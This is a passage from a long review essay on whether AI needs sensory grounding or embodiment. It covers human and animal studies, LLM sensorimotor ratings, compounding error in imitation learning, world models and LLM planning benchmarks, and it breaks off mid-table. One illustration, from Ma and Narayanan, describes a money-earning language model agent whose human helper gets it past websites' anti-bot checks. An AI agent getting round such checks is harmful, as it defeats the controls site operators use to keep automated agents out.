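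Even for pure text, the octopus argument is weaker than it looks. It relies on the claim that an octopus that didn't know what words meant would have to memorise infinitely many replies, because people always have new things to talk about. But a system that has learned general patterns doesn't need to store a separate reply for each message. An octopus that had read carpentry manuals, accident reports and physics textbooks would also know far more about how sticks behave than one that had overheard two people chatting.

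They predicted that a text-only system "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test", but it's hard to say in advance what that test would be. They wrote that if translation programs that had never seen a sentence paired with its translation became as accurate as those that had, this might mean that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. That reply is consistent, but anyone could give the same reply about the next task a text-only system masters.

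Their evidence about children is better. They cite an experiment by Patricia Kuhl in which infants learning English came to distinguish Mandarin speech sounds after brief sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not after Mandarin television or radio. Television has pictures, so the infants evidently needed a person who responded to them. But language models learn grammar from text that nobody addressed to them, so infants are a poor guide to what a machine can learn passively.

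### Could something think without any senses?

Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, defends a much stronger possibility, a "pure thinker" that thinks but has never been able to sense anything, including its own body. In the eleventh century, Avicenna described a man created fully formed in empty air, with his eyes covered and his limbs held apart so that they couldn't feel each other. Avicenna thought that this man would still know he existed. The man has senses but isn't using them. Chalmers replaces him with an AI system that has never had any senses and that starts by thinking about arithmetic.

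A system that understands the world without a body seems conceivable, and Chalmers takes what seems conceivable to be possible unless someone finds a hidden obstacle. The obstacles he considers are that all concepts might consist partly of sensory images, or that all thinking might involve the body, movement, tools or links to the environment. In each case, he finds good support for the view that *some* thinking works this way, but little for the view that *all* of it does. For example, the concept of red plausibly depends on sensory experience, but the concept of two doesn't.

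He also says a pure thinker could think about numbers, logic, causes and its own existence, and speculate about the laws of an outside world. It couldn't fully grasp the concepts of red, loud or painful, and probably not walking or dancing, and its idea of space would be purely mathematical. It also couldn't think about water or Barack Obama in the ordinary way, because nothing would connect it to them.

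Language would partly fix this. A being that receives text could think about Obama because his name reaches it through a chain of speakers that goes back to the man himself, which is how most people became able to think about him. Its sensory and bodily concepts would still be incomplete.

The step from conceivable to possible is open to dispute, and Chalmers calls his own arguments "far from conclusive". Thinking may turn out to have a hidden nature tied to sensing. Even if pure thinkers are possible, it doesn't follow that anyone could build one, or that there is a practical way to produce a thinker without using the senses. Chalmers offers a little evidence that senses add less than one might expect. Versions of GPT-4 with and without images got equal or very similar results on most standardised exams. But those exams are mostly made of words, so they were unlikely to show a difference.

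### Grounding without embodiment

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, take a middle position. They separate grounding from embodiment, by which they mean presence in physical space. Psychologists draw a similar line. *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* counts the situation a person is in and the regularities of the environment as sources of grounding alongside the body. Their argument runs as follows:

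1. An agent is intelligent if it has motivation, can predict, understands causes and learns from experience.
2. Motivation and learning from experience both need grounding, because nothing in a set of bare symbols makes one state better than another.
3. Understanding causes needs grounding too, because the agent has to act in surroundings with consistent rules and see what changes.
4. Prediction doesn't need grounding, since language models predict human language well enough to pass the Turing test.
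5. None of the four abilities needs a body, because a program can act and get feedback in a digital environment.

They conclude that intelligence requires grounding but not embodiment. They illustrate this with a language model that has to earn a certain amount of money online. It sells code fixes and small software tools, keeps notes in files, and shifts its effort towards whatever pays best. A cooperative human acts as its body, transferring the money and getting past the checks that websites use to block bots, but contributes no ideas.

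The weakest premise is the definition in step 1, because its four abilities leave out breadth. Ma and Narayanan cite programs that taught themselves Go as proof that learning needs no body. Such a program has a goal, predicts how games will go, learns the consequences of its moves by making them, and improves with experience. By their definition it is intelligent, even though it can only play board games. One of their five source definitions comes from Legg and Hutter, whose measure gives Deep Blue a very low score because it is similarly narrow.

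The conclusion is less secure if intelligence must also be broad. They say that intelligence doesn't need physical intuition. That is true of an agent that only plays Go, but a system that has to lay out a hospital ward needs a good deal of it. They think a system could get it from images and other recordings, but admit that this would be extremely inefficient and that a body may be the only tractable way. They even expect that artificial intelligence will probably arise first from embodiment. So they argue that a mind doesn't need a body, but largely concede that it may need one to learn.

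The grounding requirement is also weaker than it seems. They count people's ratings of a chatbot's answers as grounding and leave open whether text alone could provide grounding. If text alone could, the requirement would rule out almost nothing.

After a workshop of neuroscientists and AI researchers, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) proposed the opposite hypothesis in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient. They reason that the only agreed examples of intelligent agents have bodies, and that octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees behave intelligently in ways that are on a continuum with human behaviour. This is some evidence that bodies help, but it only weakly supports the claim that they are necessary, since every agreed example is also made of living cells. Ma and Narayanan make much the same objection.

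Part of the disagreement is about what "embodied" means. Fellous and colleagues count a simulated system as embodied if it senses and acts on its surroundings, keeps an identity over time and has a shape subject to physical constraints. The program that earns money online meets most of these conditions, but it has no shape and its world has no physics. The two groups still disagree about whether shape and physics matter, and neither has tested this experimentally. Fellous and colleagues suggest that language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence and that a body may be key to actual general intelligence, but it's hard to think of an observation that would distinguish the two.

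### What people and kittens can do without

Studies of animals and people can at least show what happens when one ingredient is missing. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein reported an experiment on ten pairs of kittens. Most of the pairs lived in darkness for their first two or three months. Then, for three hours a day, one kitten of each pair walked around inside a striped cylinder, wearing a harness linked to a small gondola that carried the other. The gondola copied the first kitten's steps and turns, so both saw much the same things. After about thirty hours, on average, the kittens that walked blinked at an approaching object, stretched out their paws as a surface came near, and avoided the deep side of an apparent cliff, while the kittens that were carried failed these tests.

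This is evidence that acting matters, because the carried kittens had eyes, legs and nearly the same view as the kittens that walked. But Held and Hein tested whether the kittens could guide their movements by sight, not what they understood. A carried kitten may have seen the drop without having learned to connect what it saw with its own movements. After two days of walking freely in the light, the carried kittens passed too. The result is therefore more relevant to how animals learn physical skills, and to whether a learner must intervene in the world, than to whether thought needs a body.

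According to one theory, people understand what someone else is doing by silently imitating it in their own motor system. If so, people who have never had arms should have trouble understanding arm movements. Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza (2016) tested this in eight experiments with five people born with no arms or very short ones. They compared how well these five and people with typical arms could perceive, anticipate, interpret and remember other people's arm actions. Despite some variation between individuals, the five did as well as the others. This shows that understanding an action doesn't require being able to perform it with the same limb. It doesn't show that someone could understand actions without ever having acted, because the five could see and had spent their lives acting with other parts of their bodies.

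People born blind have to learn what things look like from language and their other senses. Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny (2019) asked 20 adults born blind and two groups of sighted adults, of 20 and 35, to order animals by size and sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted groups agreed substantially on everything except colour. Sighted people found colour the easiest feature to put into words, so this result is surprising if blind people learn appearances by remembering what others tell them. The blind participants seemed instead to infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived.

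In a later study, Kim, Bedny and two colleagues found that people born blind were less likely than sighted people to call a banana yellow, but understood colour in much the same way. Both groups expected two bananas, or two stop signs, to match in colour more reliably than two cars, and they gave similar explanations. These studies bear mainly on whether understanding needs more than language. People can evidently understand a good deal about colour without seeing it, and language is probably an important source of that understanding. But the blind participants also had touch, hearing and a lifetime of handling objects, so language wasn't their only source of knowledge.

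People with severe aphasia, who have lost most of their language through brain damage, are the reverse case. Evelina Fedorenko and Rosemary Varley reviewed studies of them in 2016, and Fedorenko returned to the subject with other colleagues in 2024. Some people who can barely produce or follow a sentence can still do arithmetic, solve logic problems, work out what another person believes and find their way around. In one study, Varley and colleagues tested three men who couldn't reliably tell who did what to whom in a sentence about a man and a lion. All three could solve subtraction problems, where the order of the numbers matters.

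The samples are small, but the cases show that an adult can reason without much working language. Fellous and colleagues cite Fedorenko and Varley when they ask whether AI should keep reasoning separate from language. The aphasia cases don't bear on whether a system needs a body. They also can't show that text is too poor a source for learning to reason. The patients had used language for decades before they lost it, and a system might learn to reason from text even if it didn't then reason in words.

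### How well models know what bodies feel

Some language models have learned about the world from text alone, which no person has ever done. In *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, Ellie Pavlick explains what we can learn by comparing models with and without grounding. If both represent the same concepts in the same way, there is little reason to think that grounding matters for those concepts. If they differ, evidence from people can show which model is closer to the human mind.

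*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models' ratings of about 4,442 words with human ratings from two existing collections, which had 829 and 3,500 participants. People had rated each word on features such as how pleasant it is, how easy it is to picture, and how much they experience it through each sense and through actions of body parts such as the hand or foot. The models received the same instructions. Their ratings matched people's best on features that have little to do with the senses, less well on sensory features and worst on motor ones. Models that had learned from images came closer to people on features related to vision.

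*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, gives detailed figures for OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which had learned from text, and GPT-4, which had learned from text and images. The figures are rank correlations, where 1 means the model put the words in the same order as people did and 0 means the two orders were unrelated.

| Feature rated | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
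|---|---|---|
| Emotion, salience and ease of picturing (median) | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Senses and movement (median) | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| How easy the word is to picture | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Experience through sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Experience through foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |

The more closely a feature was linked with vision in the human ratings, the more GPT-4 tended to improve on GPT-3.5 (a correlation of 0.77 across 18 features). Xu and colleagues can't be sure that images caused this, because the two models also differed in ways that OpenAI hasn't disclosed. The visual features also started very low, so they had more room to improve. But the foot and leg ratings started almost as low and improved much less, which fits the idea that the images helped.

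The low sensory and motor figures partly reflect disagreement among people. When Xu and colleagues compared single runs of GPT-4 with single human raters, GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another on touch, taste, sight, internal bodily sensations, and actions of the hand and arm. It agreed with them less well on hearing, smell and actions of the other body parts. Not having a body can't by itself explain why a model does well with hands and badly with feet. Perhaps people write more about what they do with their hands.

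Some of the gap may also arise because models haven't learned how people use the rating scale. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a study by Wu and colleagues in which further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved models' ratings of sensory and motor strength, without adding any sensors.

Tests suggest that newer models contain more information about bodily experience than they use when not asked for it. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on abstract words such as "justice". In the main experiment, each model listed four properties, situations or associations for each of 293 words. Another model sorted the answers into sensory and motor content, emotions and internal states, social content, and word associations. Human coders who checked a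 sample largely agreed with its sorting. The models gave more word associations than people did and fewer emotions and internal states, such as the awe a person might mention in response to "art".

The models also attached the various kinds of content to different words than people did. The best model's correlation with people was about 0.38, while two groups of people would correlate with each other at about 0.97. Bigger models were not reliably closer to people, and models resembled one another more than they resembled humans. A second experiment, with different words and categories, gave almost the same result.

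Yet when Chlapanis and colleagues asked for direct ratings of 751 nouns on 14 features, the best model came within about 0.1 of the human level, and larger models did better. In two smaller models, they also found internal features that track sensory, motor or social content. Amplifying these features made the models produce more properties of that kind. The models therefore have much of the information but, when answering freely, don't use it as people do. Lack of a body might explain this, but so could training that rewards tidy, encyclopedic answers. Chlapanis and colleagues also examined different prompts, image input and instruction training, but none of these closed the gap. Nobody has yet run the test on a model that learned by controlling a robot.

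### None of them was cut off from the world

The human cases show that much of human thought doesn't require a normal body, which rules out the strongest versions of the claim that understanding needs a body. People without arms understand arm movements, blind people understand a good deal about colour, and some people reason well after losing most of their language.

But all of these people could touch things, move some part of themselves and get a response. Even Helen Keller had touch, taste and smell, and she could see and hear for the first year and a half of her life. Chalmers knows of nobody who has lived from birth without any working senses, including bodily ones, and he thinks such a person would very probably never learn to think. So the human evidence can't show what a learner could get from text alone. Only text-only models learn that way, and they do so under very different conditions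 from people. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3 trained on as much text as a person could read in 20,000 years. That much reading might make up for a lack of interaction.

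## Why is acting different from predicting?

Training on text teaches a model to predict what people write. During training, its guesses don't affect what comes next. If it gets the fifth word of a sentence wrong, it still receives the real fifth word before predicting the sixth. But an agent's fifth action affects the situation it faces when choosing its sixth. Several technical arguments conclude from this difference that a good predictor can be a poor agent. They apply to software agents as much as to robots.

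### One slip leads to another

The simplest kind of imitation learning treats acting as prediction by training a network to predict what an expert did in each recorded situation. Suppose the expert is a careful driver who keeps to the middle of the lane. The recordings hardly ever show the car near the edge of the road, so when the network steers slightly wrong and the car drifts there, the network has had few examples to learn from and will probably steer worse.

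Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let ε be the network's error rate per step in the situations the expert meets, and let T be the number of steps in the task. In the worst case, the first slip leaves the network lost for good. A slip at the first step then spoils T steps, a slip at the second spoils T − 1, and so on. The expected damage is at most

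$$\varepsilon\,(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon T^2$$

which is of order εT². If slips had no effect on later steps, it would be only εT.

With ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000, εT is one mistake. εT² is 1,000 mistakes, or one at every step, so at this length the bound rules nothing out. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a case where the expected number has an exact formula:

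$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$$

The formula fits a program that has to write a row of identical binary digits by copying the previous digit. If it miscopies a 0 as a 1, every later digit is wrong until another copying error flips it back. With the same numbers, it writes about 284 wrong digits. If someone corrected each digit before the program copied it, it would write about one.

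The remedy that Ross and his two colleagues proposed is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The expert performs the task, and a network learns to copy the recordings.
2. The network performs the task and ends up wherever its own mistakes lead.
3. The expert shows what it would have done in each situation the network reached.
4. Engineers add these answers to the earlier data, retrain the network and go back to step 2.

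The network therefore learns how to get back to the middle of the lane as well as how to stay there. The upper limit on the total penalty for mistakes falls to about uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total if the expert takes over straight afterwards. When the expert can recover within a step or two, u is small, and the limit for a thousand steps is again roughly one mistake. But when a wrong action ruins everything that follows, u can be as large as T, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than that of plain copying. In tests, DAgger beat earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game, where it learned from a human player, and at playing Super Mario Bros., where it learned from a planning program.

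Plain copying doesn't always do as badly as the worst case. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the copy's shortfall in reward, compared with the expert, can grow only in proportion to T. The result holds when the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and the network can represent the expert's policy exactly and uses the same adjustable values at every step. Training must also score the network by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action, which is how engineers usually train language models to predict text. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall, as a share of the possible reward, didn't grow with the length of the task. Tests on generating text gave a similar but less clear result.

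Imitating an expert is harder for a real robot than for a language model. A language model can match an expert's choice exactly because it picks each token from a finite list, but a robot sets its motors to values on a continuous scale, so its copy is always slightly off. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that these small differences can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even when the machine is stable, meaning that it settles by itself after a push. The expert's recordings may fit two different machines that need different corrections, and a network that applies the wrong corrections makes a stable machine unstable. In a simulation of such a case, sending no commands caused larger errors at first than the policies learned from the expert, but smaller errors by the end.

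Simchowitz and colleagues also found remedies, some of which roboticists already used for other reasons. A policy can commit to several actions at once, or choose at random among varied plausible actions. It also helps if the demonstrations cover a wide spread of situations. Their results describe the worst case, and the simulated walker in the experiments by Foster and colleagues showed no such growth, even though its actions were also continuous. Still, the results offer a reason why copying people has taken machines further in writing than in using their hands, and that reason doesn't depend on how long ago either skill evolved.

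### Does a one per cent error rate doom long answers?

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a simpler version of the argument about language models in a 2024 interview, recorded in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. Each token a model produces has some chance of taking the answer outside the set of reasonable answers. If that chance is always ε, and nothing ever brings the answer back, the chance that it is still good after n tokens is

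$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If each token a language model generates has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that the text contains no errors is about 37 per cent after 100 tokens and 0.004 per cent after 1,000. Halving the error rate only about doubles the length of text that has the same chance of being error-free. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that LeCun was still calling such models "doomed" at a New York University seminar in September 2025.

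The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on three assumptions, which Miranda (2026) lists in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*: the error rate is the same at every step, errors are independent, and no error is ever repaired. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption", but the assumption about repair matters most. If a model with a 1 per cent error rate fixes nine errors out of ten, only 0.1 per cent of steps do lasting damage, and the chance of success after 100 steps rises from 37 per cent to about 90 per cent. The chance still declines exponentially, and it falls back to 37 per cent after 1,000 steps, ten times as many as without repair.

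The calculation changes more if the system can recover from every error. Miranda suggests modelling a system that can leave the right track and return to it. If it has a 1 per cent chance of leaving at each step and, once off, a 20 per cent chance of returning, its probability of being on track settles at 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01), or about 95 per cent, and does not keep falling as the task gets longer. Miranda proposes fitting both models to the success rates of real systems but reports no results.

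In a forum debate, *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, one of LeCun's defenders gave the example of a chatbot analysing a game of chess. Sooner or later it writes that a queen has been captured when it hasn't. Chess books don't contain this kind of mistake, so the model continues as if this were true, and its output becomes less and less like its training text. The defender thought that fixing this would take a collection of models' mistakes with corrections, many times larger than the internet, and that such a collection was unlikely ever to exist. When a participant tried chess with GPT-4, it played well for about thirty moves and then suggested three illegal ones. Opponents replied that a model that writes out its reasoning can reach a wrong answer, reconsider and correct it, so the probability of error can rise and then fall, which LeCun's formula doesn't allow.

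Later results support that reply. A model that couldn't correct its mistakes would need an error rate below 0.007 per cent per token to have an even chance of writing a correct proof of 10,000 tokens. But AI systems that prove new theorems don't need to be that accurate, because they can abandon a line of reasoning that fails, and a proof checker can reject a bad step before anything depends on it. The formula describes a system that never checks or revises what it has written, but it is still a fair warning about tasks where nobody can detect or undo a mistake.

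### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

A system has to notice an error before it can repair it. A model that has learned only by copying can be bad at this, and making it more accurate doesn't remove the cause. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) open *Shaking the foundations* with an imaginary fast-food chatbot that tells a customer cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer replies that the menu is tacos, and the chatbot agrees. When asked again, it offers cheeseburgers. Ortega and colleagues explain that the model treats its own earlier sentence as if someone who knew the menu had written it.

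In the simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert, who knows where the prize is, always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of the expert correctly learns that people in the recordings open each box about half the time and always find a prize. Now the model has to choose without knowing where the prize is. It picks box 1 at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, because box 1 always had the prize in it when the expert opened it. The real chance is 50 per cent, because the model's choice, unlike the expert's, wasn't based on knowing where the prize was.

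In a longer task, this fault can prevent learning altogether. Ortega and colleagues describe a slot machine with five levers. The best lever pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The recorded expert pulls the best lever 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. The model doesn't know which lever is best, so it starts by giving each a probability of 20 per cent. Suppose it pulls lever 3 and wins nothing. The correct probability that lever 3 is the best is now

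$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.25}{0.2 \times 0.25 + 0.8 \times 0.75} \approx 8\%$$

But a model that treats its own pull as the expert's also multiplies by how likely the expert was to pull lever 3:

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.6 \times 0.25}{0.2 \times 0.6 \times 0.25 + 0.8 \times 0.1 \times 0.75} \approx 33\%$$

Losing has made the model more confident in the lever. In one simulated run, such a model chose the same poor lever on nineteen of twenty pulls. It settled on a poor lever in two of its three runs, while a model using the correct calculation ended up mostly pulling the best lever in all three.

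More recordings wouldn't help, because the recordings are accurate. The model has to learn that its own actions are interventions, so it can't use them to infer the hidden facts that guided the expert. One way to teach this is to let the model act during training, show it what happens, and have the expert say what they would have done. A model that opens the boxes itself finds a frog half the time and soon stops predicting a prize every time. The procedure resembles DAgger, but DAgger's purpose is to cover situations missing from the data.

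When the motor system sends a command, it also sends a copy to the sensory system. This seems to help the brain tell events it causes from outside ones, and may be why people can't tickle themselves. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) includes this ability among five examples of how animals model the world through action.

How much the fault matters depends on what the expert knew that the model doesn't. If the model's input already contains all the relevant facts, the effect is negligible. But a model that continues a doctor's notes can't see the patient, as the doctor could. If it writes that an urgent scan is needed, it may then treat that sentence as evidence that the patient is gravely ill.

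### What a competent agent must know

An agent that knew how its surroundings respond to its actions could foresee many of its mistakes. Brooks's robots did without most such knowledge, on the principle that the world is its own best model. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that some agents can't do without it. They showed that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals that take several steps, anyone who can set its goals and watch its choices can work out how its environment behaves, so the agent's policy must contain that information.

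The proof relies on either-or goals. Suppose a robot is about to push a sticky door a hundred times, and it has to bet on whether the door will open at least k times or fewer. A competent robot takes the first bet when k is low and the second when k is high. If it switches at 62, the door opens about 62 per cent of the time, and nobody had to look inside the robot to find out. Richens and colleagues use goals of this kind to estimate the probability that any given action leads from one state to another. The error in the estimate has a limit:

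$$\left|\hat{P}-P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

P is the true probability and P̂ is the estimate. The longest goals have n sub-goals, and the agent achieves each goal at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent would. If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is within about 7.5 percentage points for goals with 101 sub-goals, and within 2.4 points for goals with 1,001. Longer goals can also make up for unreliability. An agent that achieves goals with 1,001 sub-goals only a tenth as often as the best possible agent must still contain a model accurate to about 7 points.

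The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, that the rules never change, and that the agent sees the whole state. A kitchen meets none of these conditions exactly. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment. The result doesn't apply to agents whose goals must all be met by the very next action, because even a perfect agent of that kind need not know any of the probabilities. This may be why Brooks's robots could do as much as they did with reflexes.

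Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a random artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. The recovered model became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals, even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions.

The theorem supports the view that general agents need world models, but neither it nor the experiment shows that an agent uses its model to plan, or that it has to learn the model by acting for itself. The agents in the experiment learned from records of randomly chosen actions. The theorem also makes it hard for critics to grant that language models are competent at varied, long tasks while denying that they contain any model of the environment where they do those tasks.

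Some developers treat the theorem as a reason to train world models deliberately. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) argues that research on language agents has focused almost entirely on choosing actions, and sets out to train a language model to predict how an agent's digital environment will respond. An agent can then practise in the simulated environment, or a single model can learn both to predict and to act.

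### Learning from video

LeCun agrees that agents need world models, but his main objection is that text can't supply them. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second, so the child has received roughly 10<sup>15</sup> bytes through the eyes alone. That is fifty times the data used to train a language model of the time, which was about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> bytes. A person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to read that much text.

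Lex Fridman, the interviewer, objected that language is already compressed. The objection is strong because consecutive moments of vision are nearly identical, while most sentences in a book are new, so the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much there is to learn from them. People born blind miss almost all of LeCun's 10<sup>15</sup> bytes and still grow up to understand the physical world well. LeCun could answer that touch carries about as much data as sight, as he said in the same interview. But he also said that babies learn mostly by observation, since they can hardly affect anything in their first months. His comparison is therefore an argument for richer data rather than for acting.

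It is hard to learn from video by the method that works for text. A language model can give a probability to every possible next token, but nobody knows a good way to do this for every possible next frame. If a camera pans across a room, no system can predict the texture of a carpet that hasn't come into view yet. LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network turns a whole image or video into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a version with parts missing. A third network, the predictor, then tries to work out the first list from the second. The lists can leave out the carpet's texture, so the system doesn't have to waste effort on it. (The training has to prevent the networks from giving the same list for everything, which would make prediction easy and useless.)

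To act, such a system also needs to predict how each possible action would change the list. It can then try out sequences of actions in its model and choose the one whose predicted result best fits the goal. A trip from New York to Paris requires plans at several levels, from catching a flight down to the muscle movements for getting out of a chair. In 2024 LeCun said nobody knew how to train a system to learn those levels.

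*V-JEPA 2* (2025), from Meta, tested the idea on robots. The model first learned from over a million hours of internet video, about sixty times as long as LeCun's four-year-old has been awake. This stage included no data on what anyone's motors or muscles were doing. The model then used less than 62 hours of robot recordings to learn how a robot arm's movements change a scene. With no further training, it controlled arms in two laboratories, picking up and placing objects to match a picture of the desired result. It received no reward and no practice at these particular tasks.

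This is good evidence that a system can learn much of a usable world model by watching, and needs only a little data about actions to use it. That counts against the claim that a learner has to act from the start. It also counts against LeCun's emphasis on the amount of visual data, because the model had watched for far longer than a four-year-old and could do far less. It could move an object to match a picture, but that is a short task, and a person had to supply the picture.

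The survey *World Models* (2026) describes the JEPA line as a shift towards learning which parts of the future are predictable and relevant. More recent systems combine prediction with control more closely. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), advances in video generation and "world-action models" have made predicting the world, simulating interaction and generating actions less distinct from one another.

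Language models trained on images have done better than LeCun expected. In 2024 he called their visual abilities "basically hacks" and said they didn't understand intuitive physics. Spinelli and Martins (2026), in *Embodied GPT-5.1*, connected OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to a small wheeled robot and asked it to find and touch a toy penguin. The model received one still image at a time and could make the robot drive forwards, reverse or turn. In one run, the penguin was slightly to the left, and the robot drove so far forward that the penguin disappeared from view. The model inferred that the penguin must now be off to the left and turned the robot that way. This inference is a prediction about the effect of the model's own action, and Spinelli and Martins report that the model had no training in controlling a body.

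The robot touched a penguin in four of five trials. But later in the same run, the model lost sight of its target again and headed for a different penguin across the room, apparently without accounting for the fact that the first one couldn't have moved. A simple rule, such as turning towards the side where the object was last visible, might also have produced the successful turn, but the study didn't compare the model with such a rule. The study gives some evidence of a world model for large, slow movements, but no evidence about the forces involved in gripping a cup.

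### Does reinforcement learning remove the problem?

The arguments about compounding error and about mistaking actions for evidence concern systems that learn by copying. Developers now also train leading language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model continues from its own earlier output. As in DAgger, much of the training therefore happens in situations created by the model's own mistakes. The model gets less guidance than a DAgger learner, because a reward may only show whether the whole attempt succeeded, while DAgger's expert gives the right action at every step. But it doesn't need an expert, so it can make far more attempts. Attempts that fail, or that recover from a mistake, also provide the kind of data about mistakes that LeCun's defender thought would never exist.

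The model also learns the consequences of its own actions. If it keeps pulling a poor lever, it gets less reward, and training makes it less likely to pull that lever again. LeCun also objected that a model uses the same amount of computation on every token, however hard the question is. Reasoning models trained this way use more computation on harder questions by writing more tokens before they answer.

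So there is no longer a general argument that a text predictor can't become a good agent. But reinforcement learning helps most in situations like the ones a model has practised. A model that has learned to recover when a program fails its tests has not necessarily learned to recover after offending a supplier. Practice is also much easier to provide in software than with real dishes. Pezzulo and colleagues point out that in AI for robots, any stage of learning by interaction is usually much shorter than the passive training before it.

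Some mistakes also remain harmful however well the system has learned, because u, the harm done by a single wrong action, depends partly on the world. An agent can rewrite a bad paragraph, but it can't take back a sent email. When an error can't be undone, the agent has to avoid making it, and LeCun's formula is nearly right. How often a model makes mistakes and how often it recovers will therefore differ between kinds of work, and researchers can find out only by measuring, for example, how long a task it can finish.

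## Can language models plan and carry out long tasks?

A long task usually needs a plan, and planning is easier to test than most parts of acting because a program can check a plan one step at a time. AI researchers define planning as finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. Their favourite test is Blocksworld, a formal version of the children's blocks that Minsky's robot had to stack.

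### A problem with three blocks

A hand can hold one block at a time and can pick up a block only if nothing is on top of it. At the start, block C sits on block A, and A and B stand on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The shortest plan has six actions:

1. Lift C off A.
2. Put C on the table.
3. Pick up B.
4. Put B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Put A on B.

The two parts of the goal interfere with each other. If the hand puts A on B first, it has to take A off before it can move B. If it puts B on C first, A is stuck underneath both.

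Looking ahead far enough to avoid such traps takes a lot of computation. If there are *b* possible actions at each step, there are *b<sup>d</sup>* sequences of *d* actions. With three choices per step, there are 729 sequences of six actions and more than 10<sup>19</sup> sequences of forty. The number of states grows quickly too. Three blocks can stand in 13 arrangements, five in 501 and ten in about 59 million.

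A classical planner, such as Shakey's STRIPS or one of its modern successors, searches through these possibilities explicitly. To avoid trying them all, it estimates how far each state is from the goal and explores the most promising states first. One old way to make this estimate is to assume that actions never undo anything, so the hand is still empty after lifting C, and add up the actions needed for each part of the goal. In the problem above, getting A onto B takes three actions and getting B onto C takes two, so the estimate is five. The shortest plan takes six, because the estimate leaves out putting C down. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, found that this crude method ranked problems almost in order of the length of their shortest plans, with an average correlation of 0.93 across three kinds of problem.

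A language model writes its plan as text, without a separate search program. Before giving the plan, a reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, in which it can try a move, detect a problem and back up. Many classical planners are guaranteed to find a plan if one exists, given enough time and memory, and never to output an invalid one, but a language model offers neither guarantee.

### From five blocks to hundreds

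The claim that language models can't plan comes largely from Subbarao Kambhampati's research group at Arizona State University. GPT-4 did badly on most of the Blocksworld tests in *PlanBench* (2022), the group's set of planning tests for language models. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports similar failures for GPT-3 and another early model, BLOOM. The problems had at most five blocks, and most needed eight actions or fewer. In a preliminary test, 70 per cent of people found the shortest plan.

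The group also disguised the problems in Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the same rules but gives actions unrelated names, such as "attack" for picking up a block. The names make no difference to a classical planner, but early language models solved almost none of the disguised problems. This suggested that the models had been relying on familiar words about blocks rather than working from the rules.

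Reasoning models did better. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) tested OpenAI's o1, a large reasoning model (LRM), which solved nearly all of the ordinary problems. When random strings replaced the names, it solved 37 per cent of 600 problems and took almost two minutes on each. A classical planner solved all 600 in about a quarter of a second each.

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) uses much harder tests. Its 360 new problems are of eight kinds from the 2023 International Planning Competition and include Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. The models couldn't run code or use other tools, and a program checked every plan. The planning program Scorpion Maidu, a winner of the competition, had half an hour per problem.

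| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with disguised names |
|---|---|---|
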